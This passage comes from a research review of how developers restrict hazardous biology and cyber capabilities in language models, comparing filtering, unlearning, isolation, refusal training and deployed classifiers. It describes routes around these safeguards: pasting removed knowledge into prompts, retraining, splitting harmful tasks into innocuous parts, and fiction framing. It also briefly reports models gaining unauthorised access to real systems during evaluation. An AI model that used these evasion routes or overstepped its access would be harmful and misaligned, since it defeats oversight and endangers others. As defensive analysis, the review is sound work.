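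They illustrate the argument with animals. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer then forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept completely. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can restore the concept in one sentence by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

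The general claim is that

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and X is the removed knowledge. With X in the prompt, the restricted model behaves like the unrestricted one. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and they include knowledge that the model never learned in the first place. No removal method can do better than a reference model, so if a reference model can reason about tigers once someone describes them, better unlearning will not help. They conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model.

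The paper contains no experiment, and its examples favor its argument. In one, a short sentence is enough to define a tiger for anyone who knows about cats. But the papers on hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining total about 150 million tokens, far more than fits in a prompt. A user would have to know which few pages matter, and the model would have to make sense of them without a specialist's background.

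O'Brien and colleagues tested the claim on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous-biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version, and both the question and the abstract in the "open-book" version.

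The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. Every combination of safeguards failed when the team retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

These results confirm the argument for simple look-up. The open-book questions were designed to require only finding a statement in one abstract, so the results don't show whether a filtered model could combine several papers, notice that one of them is wrong, or adapt a method to new conditions. A person would most need an expert for those tasks, and a model without the background knowledge may do them badly.

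*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes missing knowledge much further by training models on anonymised text so that they learn almost no facts. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama trained this way answered 3.8% of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for a model trained on ordinary text. When the prompt contained the necessary text, the models without facts had confidence that matched their accuracy more closely, with the average mismatch falling from 0.128 to 0.091 in the reported comparison. This is a result about calibration rather than accuracy, but it gives no sign that a model has to remember facts about a subject to use a text about it.

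A model with a deleted module should be able to use a helpful document in its prompt, just as a filtered model can, because it keeps its general reading ability. It is unknown whether this holds for GRAM or REX, because their published scores come from tests without such a document.

### Unlearning that spoils reading

Unlike filtering, many unlearning methods also stop a model from using the removed facts when they are supplied in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, measured this by teaching Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B facts about a standard set of invented authors. They then used six unlearning methods to make the models forget 5% of the authors, and asked about the forgotten ones with the relevant passage in the prompt.

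On Gemma, RMU and two forms of gradient ascent reduced performance on these questions almost to zero. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones, reduced it less, but still by more than 15%. In one example, the models were asked how a Kuwaiti author brings his native country into his French writing, and the answer was in the passage they were given. Only the UNDIAL model answered correctly, and the RMU model produced repeated nonsense syllables.

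The nonsense fits how RMU works, because a passage about the restricted subject triggers the misdirected internal states as readily as a question does.

Peng and colleagues regard the effect as a defect because they are concerned with copyright and privacy. Someone who asks a company to forget their personal records may still want help with a letter that contains them. They therefore add a training term that rewards the model for answering as the original model did whenever the passage is present. With this term, the average score (maximum 1) over three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU's score rose from below 0.05 to at least 0.97 on both models. The models' ability to recall the facts without the passage changed by only two or three percentage points on average.

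A developer who wants to restrict hazardous biology would leave this term out, since a model that cannot read about the subject is more restricted than one that merely hasn't memorised it. Unlearning can therefore do better than filtering against this route. But retraining undoes both RMU and circuit breaking, so this would mainly protect a model whose weights the developer controls. It also affects harmless users, such as a vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper and gets nonsense back.

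### Agents that can search

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a search engine or a database, to carry out a task in several steps. It can fetch documents that the user doesn't have and perhaps doesn't know about, so it may recover the information that filtering removed even if no one pastes anything into the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that search weakens filtering where harmful information is easy to find, but they add that a model probably offers little extra help in such cases because the person could use the search engine directly. This argument is convincing when the answer is on one page, but less so when it is spread over a hundred technical papers, because people use agents to read and combine such sources. How much a filtered agent helps beyond its sources depends on its general reasoning, which developers are trying hard to improve. Filtering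 is therefore likely to protect less against published material over time, while knowledge that never appears in public documents should stay out of reach.

Retrieved text is also a problem for refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that language models often behave unsafely once they have retrieval tools. The model already has the knowledge in that case, and the retrieved text seems to change how it behaves.

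A provider that runs the agent can screen the documents the agent fetches, which might be easier than screening users' questions. An unfiltered model can reveal something dangerous in reply to a short, innocently worded question, but a filtered model needs the dangerous text itself, which is longer and probably easier to recognise. Shumailov and colleagues warn that such screening also has limits, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on the context in which someone asks for it.

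An alternative to removing certain knowledge is to teach the model that it is off limits. The developer would have to foresee every harmful use, and a refusal can reveal which information is dangerous. If a model explains ten chemical recipes but refuses to explain another, a malicious user learns which one to look up.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Refusal training and many content filters depend on the apparent purpose of each request. But a harmful project usually includes a lot of ordinary work, such as summarising an article, converting a file or writing a short program, which thousands of people request with no bad intent. If the purpose is visible only from all the requests together, a rule applied to each request separately provides no basis for refusing any of them.

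Making the rule stricter doesn't solve this, because the text of a request still doesn't show who is asking. A developer who lowers the refusal threshold enough to block the harmful project will also turn away everyone who needs one of its parts for something else. Looking at a user's whole history helps more, but a provider can see only the requests sent to its own service from accounts it can link.

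In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used their DecompBench benchmark to test leading agents on harmful tasks. The agents usually refused tasks given whole, but when the same tasks were split into separate parts, they refused far less often and frequently achieved the harmful goal.

If a customer splits a Lisp project into pieces, both coding assistants can plan the program, but at least one piece will require writing Lisp. The assistant trained to refuse may well write it if that piece doesn't look like a request for Lisp, whereas the assistant that lacks knowledge of Lisp will write it badly however the customer words the request.

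Removing specialist knowledge protects against division of a task only when at least one essential part needs that knowledge. Hazardous biology probably meets this condition, because much of its difficulty is in specialist detail. Many cyberattacks may not, since they rely on programming and system administration that any useful coding assistant must have. A user could also divide the task and supply a document for the one part that the model can't do.

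This argument is based on how the methods work. No one knows whether filtered, unlearned or isolated models withstand divided tasks better than models trained to refuse. Testing this would require tasks in which only some parts need restricted knowledge, with those parts scored separately from the rest.

### Routes against restrictions

In the table, "tested" means researchers ran an experiment on at least one method of that type, and "argued only" means the case rests on reasoning alone. "Unknown" means the studies above leave the question open.

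| Route | Refusal training | Unlearning | Isolation | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from retained facts | Tested in one weak version, which held up worse on several-step questions | Tested: supporting facts usually remain, and several-step questions often recover answers | Unknown | Argued only: the facts left in may imply some of what the filter took out |
| Documents in the prompt | Tested: models with retrieval tools often behave unsafely | Tested: many methods spoil the use of the text, and RMU almost prevents it | Unknown | Tested: the model uses the text |
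| Documents in the prompt, after retraining | Unknown | Tested: circuit breaking fails | Unknown | Tested: fails, even with circuit breaking added |
| Harmless-looking parts | Tested: refusals become much rarer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

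## Whether capabilities can be separated

Removing a restricted capability can also harm legitimate users. If their tasks need the same knowledge, those tasks suffer too.

### What a task needs

Let N(t) be the set of things a model must know or be able to do to perform task t. The set may include specialist facts, general reasoning, and shared skills such as planning or reading code. If a developer removes a set R, a restricted task h fails when R contains anything from N(h), and a wanted task w is unharmed when R contains nothing from N(w). The developer can therefore block h at no cost only if h needs something that none of the wanted tasks needs:

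N(h) ⊄ N(w₁) ∪ N(w₂) ∪ …

Writing a Lisp program, for example, requires knowing Lisp's macros, understanding recursion and being able to plan a program. People who use the assistant for Python also need it to understand recursion and plan programs, so the developer can safely remove only its knowledge of macros.

Losing one item often makes a real task harder but not impossible. Many tasks can also be done in several ways, and the developer would have to block each one.

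Even if the condition holds, a model may store dangerous and harmless knowledge in the same weights. This problem, called entanglement, differs from overlap between tasks because training might change where a model stores its knowledge of virology, but it can't change how much virology a vaccine researcher needs.

### Harmless parts that add up

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) doubt that unlearning can fully control what a model is able to do, mainly because tasks overlap. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact or pattern, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. Harmless pieces can therefore add up to a harmful capability. For instance, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild an exploit from basic programming concepts, all of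 which ordinary programmers need.

They also argue that some things are much harder to remove than others. Undoing the effect of particular training examples is relatively straightforward. General knowledge is harder to remove because many documents teach it. The hardest cases are knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts and abilities that arise from a combination of others, such as language understanding and reasoning. No particular documents are responsible for these. This is a problem for unlearning, and also for data filtering and capability isolation, which both depend on labelling the text that teaches a capability. In these cases there may be no such text.

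Removing a capability can also make a model worse at avoiding harm. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. A coding assistant could then write insecure programs for customers who never asked about attacks. A provider could have an unrestricted model check the assistant's code, but someone running a downloaded copy would have to arrange their own check.

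The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument is a good reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a model can rebuild a capability it has lost. That probably depends on the subject, with software exploits easier to rebuild than laboratory methods.

### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Interpretability researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but had tested this only by changing the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it by changing the model.

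They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. They used SGTM, which makes biology articles train a small reserved group of parameters, but did not delete that group afterwards. They used SGTM for none of the training steps in one model, the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in four others, and every step in the sixth. They didn't spread the SGTM steps at random through training, because they expected that absorption would then separate biology substantially even if few steps used SGTM.

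To check that the models differed, the team ran test articles through each one and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each article, which gave one point per article. They then measured how far the biology points lay from the other points, relative to the spread within each group. By all three measures they used, biology moved away from the rest as the share of SGTM steps rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, leaving three models in which biology was fairly entangled with other topics and three in which it was fairly separate.

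The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA trains the model to predict restricted text less well, concentrating on the words it predicts most confidently. WDR trains the model on the text to be kept while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values. When a model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the team measured how much its loss on other text had risen. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without SGTM.

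| Method | Cost to general knowledge | Cost to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The WGA result is the most convincing, because it holds for both kinds of knowledge and the six models divide into the same two groups as before. RMU's fourfold reduction matters less in practice, because its damage to general knowledge was already about a hundredth of WDR's, and the model with only 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated models.

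All six models had the same training data and went through the same unlearning methods, so neither can explain the differences. At least some of the damage from unlearning therefore comes from how a model stores its knowledge, which a developer can influence during pretraining. This weakens the objection that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to separate.

However, the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too. A likely one is localisation, meaning where in the parameters the knowledge sits. SGTM separates the hidden states and also gathers biology knowledge into reserved parameters, so unlearning might do less damage just because that knowledge is in one place.

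Another possible explanation is how much biology the models knew. In the earlier Wikipedia experiment with SGTM, fully applying strict masks left even the complete model with little knowledge of biology. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting loss, but this only partly corrects for the difference, since a model that knows less has less knowledge to remove.

The team also didn't retrain the models after unlearning. They measured the side effects of unlearning, and a method with few side effects may still be easy to undo.

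### Where a capability sits

If a capability were confined to a few components, a developer could remove it by editing only those components. Several unlearning methods try this. Barez and colleagues describe one example, in which Guo and colleagues identified the layers where a model looks up facts and edited only those layers. In 2026 Boglioni and colleagues introduced LACUNA, a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods locate their targets.

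*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) proposes that a capability is better described as a low-rank pattern than as the function of a single component. Such a pattern is a small set of directions spread over many of the model's weight matrices. A single neuron or attention head can take part in several capabilities, and a capability can involve many components.

To find such a pattern, they attach LoRA adapters throughout the model, each with a rank of only 2, and train them to make the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a question x with a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect answer y⁻, training shrinks the gap

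log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

towards zero. If the model gives "bonjour" a probability of 80% as the French for "hello" and "adios" 10%, the gap is log 8, or about 2.1. It reaches zero when both are equally likely. A second term penalises the adapters for having any effect on general text, and two more keep the changes small and concentrated.

The researchers compared SCALPEL with eight methods that find the components most important to a task and corrupt them with noise. They tested translation, common sense, moral reasoning, reasoning by analogy, and identifying who receives something. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed a book to" with "Anna". The table gives results for this last task on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and the general score is the average accuracy on 24 kinds of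 task.

| Method | Fall in accuracy on the task | Perplexity | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Causal tracing | 0.38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching | 0.30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |

Causal tracing corrupts a model's activity and checks which components restore the right answer when repaired. The components it found mattered to the task but also to almost everything else, so damaging them broke the model. None of the eight methods kept a general score above 0.25 on this task.

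This is good evidence that finding the important components is not enough to remove a capability cleanly. It is weaker evidence that capabilities are low-rank patterns, because SCALPEL was also trained to protect general ability, while the methods it was compared with only added noise. In this comparison, SCALPEL also changed only ten components per task. A fairer test would use the same protective terms to train an edit confined to the located components.

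The results for different ranks also raise doubts. A rank-4 adapter can make every change that a rank-2 adapter can, so it should remove at least as much if training works well. On common sense questions, though, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 0.21, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by only 0.03. Fu and colleagues take the generally weaker results at higher ranks as support for their theory, but chance or training difficulties could also explain them. Each test set had only about 20 to 40 questions, so one answer could change the score by 0.025 to 0.05.

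SCALPEL's accuracy losses on the five tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.43, so the model kept much of each ability. Nobody retrained the models to see whether the lost accuracy would return, and a method that only evens out the probabilities of two answers seems likely to hide an ability without erasing it. The adapters for related tasks had similar patterns, which suggests that related abilities share directions in the weights. If so, this matters for dual use, because a pattern that removes hazardous virology would probably overlap with one that removes immunology.

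### Well-connected facts

Entanglement might also affect whether a fact survives unlearning. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this with facts about Harry Potter and about United States senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a network for each subject by linking names that appear together in the source text. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, and the senator network is somewhat larger.

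A question's entanglement score depends on how often it names each entity and how close those entities are to the most prominent ones, called anchors:

score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is the number of times entity n appears in the question, and hops(n) is the number of links from n to the nearest anchor. A question with one anchor and one entity two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

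The team tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The effect of unlearning on this relationship depended on the method:

| | Correlation between score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After Who's Harry Potter | 0.16 to 0.33 |
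| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The team combined gradient ascent with a penalty for letting the models drift on other text. After this training, the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject.

Shah and colleagues infer that the Who's Harry Potter method, which teaches the model to continue the unwanted text with generic words, mostly suppresses its answers and leaves the routes to the facts in place. They think gradient ascent damages the storage itself. In their account, a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts to be forgotten, so training disturbs those parameters repeatedly. If they are right, a similar mechanism could explain why adjacent knowledge degrades, since training would also disturb legitimate facts that share those parameters. The study didn't test this, because it measured recall only of facts the models were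 supposed to forget.

To test whether entanglement causes the difference, the team reworded questions to raise or lower their entanglement scores without changing their meaning. Raising the score increased correct recall from 11% to 69% after the Who's Harry Potter method but reduced it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering the score reduced recall from 74% to 12% after Who's Harry Potter and increased it from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

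These large shifts may have a simpler explanation. The team raised scores by naming more characters or people, for example by replacing a pronoun, and extra names are clues. A model that still holds the facts would benefit from them, while a model trained to do badly on Harry Potter text might do worse the more the question resembles that text. The figures are also not fully consistent, because before the rewording, the models treated with gradient ascent answered 37% of the high-scoring questions and 13% of the low-scoring ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a negative correlation.

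Testing with only one kind of question can mislead a developer about whether unlearning worked. One unlearning method might make sparsely connected facts look forgotten while well-connected ones can still be recovered, and a different method could produce the opposite pattern.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

REX gives the clearest measure of how much accuracy current models lose when a capability is removed, because Jin and colleagues separated the MMLU subjects close to the restricted one from the rest. For biology, the close subjects are the ten biology and health subjects mentioned earlier, which accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost accuracy. For cybersecurity, they are four computer science subjects, which contain 3% of the questions but accounted for 27% to 46% of the loss.

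The table shows accuracy in the original model, in the restricted base model, and in the public model after 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

| | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 → 66.9 → 72.8% | 81.7 → 79.0 → 79.7% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 → 68.2 → 76.8% | 84.4 → 83.2 → 83.5% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 → 59.8 → 66.5% | 73.1 → 70.3 → 71.2% |
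| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 → 58.5 → 65.3% | 82.5 → 81.4 → 81.8% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 → 72.1 → 77.4% | 85.0 → 84.4 → 84.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 → 47.3 → 59.2% | 74.5 → 72.7 → 73.8% |

Jin and colleagues present this as reassuring because general ability mostly survives, and for most users it is. Someone who wants help with history or contract law would hardly notice the difference, but a nurse or a biology student would. The original Qwen3.5 got 13% of the biology and health questions wrong, and the public model got 27% wrong. The error rate also roughly doubled on Intern-S2, and it rose from about 19% to 34% on Gemma 4. Users can't easily work around these errors, because a model that has lost knowledge may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

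A hospital could get the full version if the developer offers one and accepts its application. People who download the public weights don't have that option, and neither do students or small clinics that can't prove who they are. The loss therefore falls on people who work closest to the dangerous subject but lack trusted access. Over-refusal harms much the same group, but they can at least see when a model refuses.

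Preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects seems to conflict with lasting removal of hazardous knowledge. The original Intern-S2 still scored 85.8% on the neighbouring subjects after RMU cleanup alone, compared with 68.2% after excision and cleanup. But fine-tuning restored nearly all the hazardous knowledge in the model that had only received cleanup, so its neighbouring knowledge survived partly because cleanup had removed so little overall. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that cleanup suppresses answers to the test, while excision removes the surrounding knowledge as well.

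However, a method can lower scores on neighbouring subjects without permanently removing the hazardous knowledge. RMU, used alone as a baseline, lowered Gemma 4's score on those subjects to 60.4%, about the same as REX did, but fine-tuning still restored much of the model's hazardous biology knowledge.

Removing knowledge before training may do less damage to other capabilities. The weakly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* lost almost nothing on MMLU as a whole, though the models in that study had much less knowledge to begin with and the comparison wasn't limited to biology. The damage also depends on where the developer draws the boundary, as with the weak and strict filters in the Wikipedia experiment.

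### Protecting the harmless half of a pair

Checking a firmware update for flaws and preparing an attack on the same firmware involve much the same words and reasoning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) proposes a way to separate pairs like this. Most unlearning methods protect general web text or a broad set of instructions, but not the legitimate knowledge most closely related to the hazard. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) instead protects the harmless member of each pair.

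The developer runs harmless questions from the dual-use field through the model and records the input h that reaches a chosen layer for each token. The average of h hᵀ over all tokens shows which directions the harmless questions use most. OBU keeps the smallest set of leading directions V that accounts for 95% of the total squared size of the inputs, and builds a filter:

P = I − V Vᵀ

The filter deletes the part of an input that lies along V. Unlearning then trains a change ΔW to the layer's weights, but the change acts only on the filtered input, so the layer computes

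W h + ΔW P h

If h lies entirely along V, then P h = 0 and the output stays exactly as it was.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, all harmless inputs lie along (1, 0), and filtering removes the part of an input in that direction. A harmless input of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), so unlearning can't affect it. A hazardous input of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which leaves something for unlearning to act on. But a hazardous input of (3, 0) lies in the same direction as the harmless ones, so it also becomes (0, 0) and unlearning can't affect it.

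Whether OBU works therefore depends on how much hazardous activity lies outside the protected directions. Ronchetti found that the protected directions took up an average of only 8% of the dimensions in the last quarter of the attention output layers of four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. That leaves most dimensions free, but OBU can work only if hazardous inputs activate some of them.

The results suggest that whether capabilities can be separated varies between models. Training with the filter lowered compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. A version that edits the weights directly, without training, lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 31.5% on Granite and from 41.1% to 39.1% on Gemma. This removed about half of Granite's accuracy above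 chance and about an eighth of Gemma's.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the directions found in the sample of harmless questions, so the model may still do worse on legitimate questions unlike any in the sample. The guarantee also leaves out the remaining 5% of the inputs' squared size, which could contain rare but important technical distinctions. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% protects more, but it leaves as little as 27% of the dimensions free for unlearning.

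OBU held up moderately well against attempts at recovery. On Qwen3.5-4B, placing one legitimate scientific example before a hazardous request raised the OBU model's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, and the original model's from 17.9% to 37.4%. When Ronchetti retrained the models on hazardous text, ordinary unlearning with LoRA lost half its effect within 30 steps, while both versions of OBU resisted for all 100 steps of the test. The test was far shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used on filtered models. Compliance rates also don't show whether a model is unwilling or unable to help.

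### Facts and skills

Nearly all of this evidence is about factual knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues measured how well models predict encyclopedia articles on biology, Shah and colleagues asked about characters and senators, and Jin and colleagues used four-choice questions. These experiments show that developers can weaken a field of knowledge much more than general ability, though neighbouring fields are also weakened to some extent. This is encouraging for restricting hazardous biology, which depends heavily on specialist facts.

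There is less evidence about skills. SCALPEL targeted abilities such as translation and moral reasoning but only weakened them. GRAM's Lisp module came closer to a practical skill, but Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Lisp code, not whether it could write working programs. The clearest success was the arithmetic experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, in which small models lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Each operation has its own symbol, which made the data easy to divide, but most dangerous skills have no such marker.

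The ability to find security flaws in software is especially hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Someone looking for a flaw reads a program, works out what its author assumed, and searches for an input that breaks the assumption. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug does much the same. The skill requires few facts that only attackers use, so a model may learn it from general programming training even if the developer removes every document about attacks. In terms of the earlier condition, almost everything in N(h) also belongs to some N(w).

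Before fine-tuning, REX reduced all three models' scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to near chance. These scores don't show that the models became worse at finding flaws in code, because a model can lose information about tools and known attacks and still analyze unfamiliar code well. The lower computer science scores suggest the method removed some general knowledge of computing, but they also come from multiple-choice tests.

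Researchers could test this directly by giving the original and restricted models the same programs, some with security flaws and some with ordinary bugs, and counting how many of each they find. If the restricted model found fewer security flaws but just as many bugs, the skill of finding security flaws would be at least partly separable from that of finding ordinary bugs. If both counts fell, the developer would have to choose between offering a worse programming assistant and restricting who can use a good one.

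## What deployed systems show

For its most capable models, Anthropic restricts who can use a good programming assistant instead of offering everyone a worse one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only customers in trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next release, on 9 November, and again called Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model".

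The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, also declines advanced cyber requests. A user can't tell from a refusal alone whether a model has the skill. Fable's model clearly does, since approved customers use the same model for the work that Fable blocks.

### From the request to the answer

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July, describes how Anthropic screens exchanges with the model. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. When it flags an exchange, a separate language model also examines it, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited cyber work and kept adding new attacks written by automated testers.

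When a request to Fable is blocked, a weaker model answers it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. With Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cyber requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not flag requests, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

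With the production classifiers off, Opus 5 relies on ordinary refusal training. In that condition, it gave harmless responses to 96.3% of harmful single requests across 16 policy areas and declined only 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In several areas, the failures clustered in requests presented as fiction or mock-ups, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends on wording. A 3.7% failure rate would be high for a dangerous skill if anyone could try as often as they liked, which gives Anthropic a clear reason to add a second barrier.

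Vetting establishes who is asking, which a model can't determine from a prompt. Anthropic began vetting in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first model of this line, which it offered to eleven partners and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By October it had expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and those that qualify have fewer requests blocked. Enterprise customers outside the programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws, where Anthropic limits the task instead of vetting the user.

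### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers also interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic ran several models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks in science and engineering. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of its calls, in 26% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 5's classifiers flagged only 5% of its calls. Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although the two models score about the same on several other programming tests. The interruptions probably explain part of the gap, but Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5 with the classifiers off, so it is unclear how much.

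A developer can revise this sort of safeguard without pretraining the model again. For Opus 5, Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but kept blocking them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. A filter on training documents could hardly allow one search and prevent the other, since both use much the same knowledge. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also revised the safeguards for Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

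Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, which affects many of the same specialists who would be harmed by removing the knowledge. But they get an answer from a somewhat weaker model instead of a confidently wrong one, and they can use the full model if they are approved.

### Behind the safeguards

Outside testers made little progress against Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful example tasks, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work on others. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that also failed after 150 attempts per task. This is decent evidence that casual misuse is hard. But Anthropic chose the testers and the tasks, and far more people can attack a public model over a much longer period.

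The tests also measured the whole system, and the model still has the skill when the classifiers are removed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which it discussed again in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a mistake in the test environment had left them connected to the internet.

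Anyone who stole the weights would have the model in that state. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. On 30 November it announced that it would postpone its next model by six weeks to improve security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, while HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, partly to protect model weights better. In either case, the skill would remain in the model.

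### Opus 4.7: turning one skill down

Anthropic has tried to limit the capability itself at least once. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to weaken them more than the model's other abilities.

Opus 4.7 still improved at general programming. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

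Opus 4.7 therefore reached 83% of Mythos Preview's score in programming and 88% in cybersecurity. A strong reduction specific to cybersecurity should have made the second percentage clearly lower than the first. These ratios are only a rough guide because the two tests differ in difficulty. CyberGym also tests only one skill, and the reduction may have targeted others.

A proper test would compare Opus 4.7 with a control model trained in the same way but without the reduction. Mythos Preview is a poor substitute because it is stronger overall. In the announcement, Anthropic describes no such control and does not explain its method. The company might have filtered documents, applied unlearning or trained the model less on security tasks, and earlier experiments suggest that these methods would differ greatly in how well they withstand retraining. Anthropic has said it had not used GRAM in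 any production model.

Whatever the method was, Anthropic supplemented it by releasing Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests. It also opened the Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work the classifiers would obstruct.

### Opus 5: leaving out the lessons

A developer can also choose not to train a model in a particular skill. Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes any such skill to general improvement. It took the same approach with Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). The table compares these two models with Mythos 5. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with safeguards off. The programming figure in the last column is for Fable 5.

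| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: targets with at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
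| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The exploit tests separate finding a vulnerability in a program from exploiting it, which means making the program do what an attacker wants. In the Firefox test, the models started from known crashes in an old version of the browser, without some of its usual defences, and had to turn one into a working exploit.

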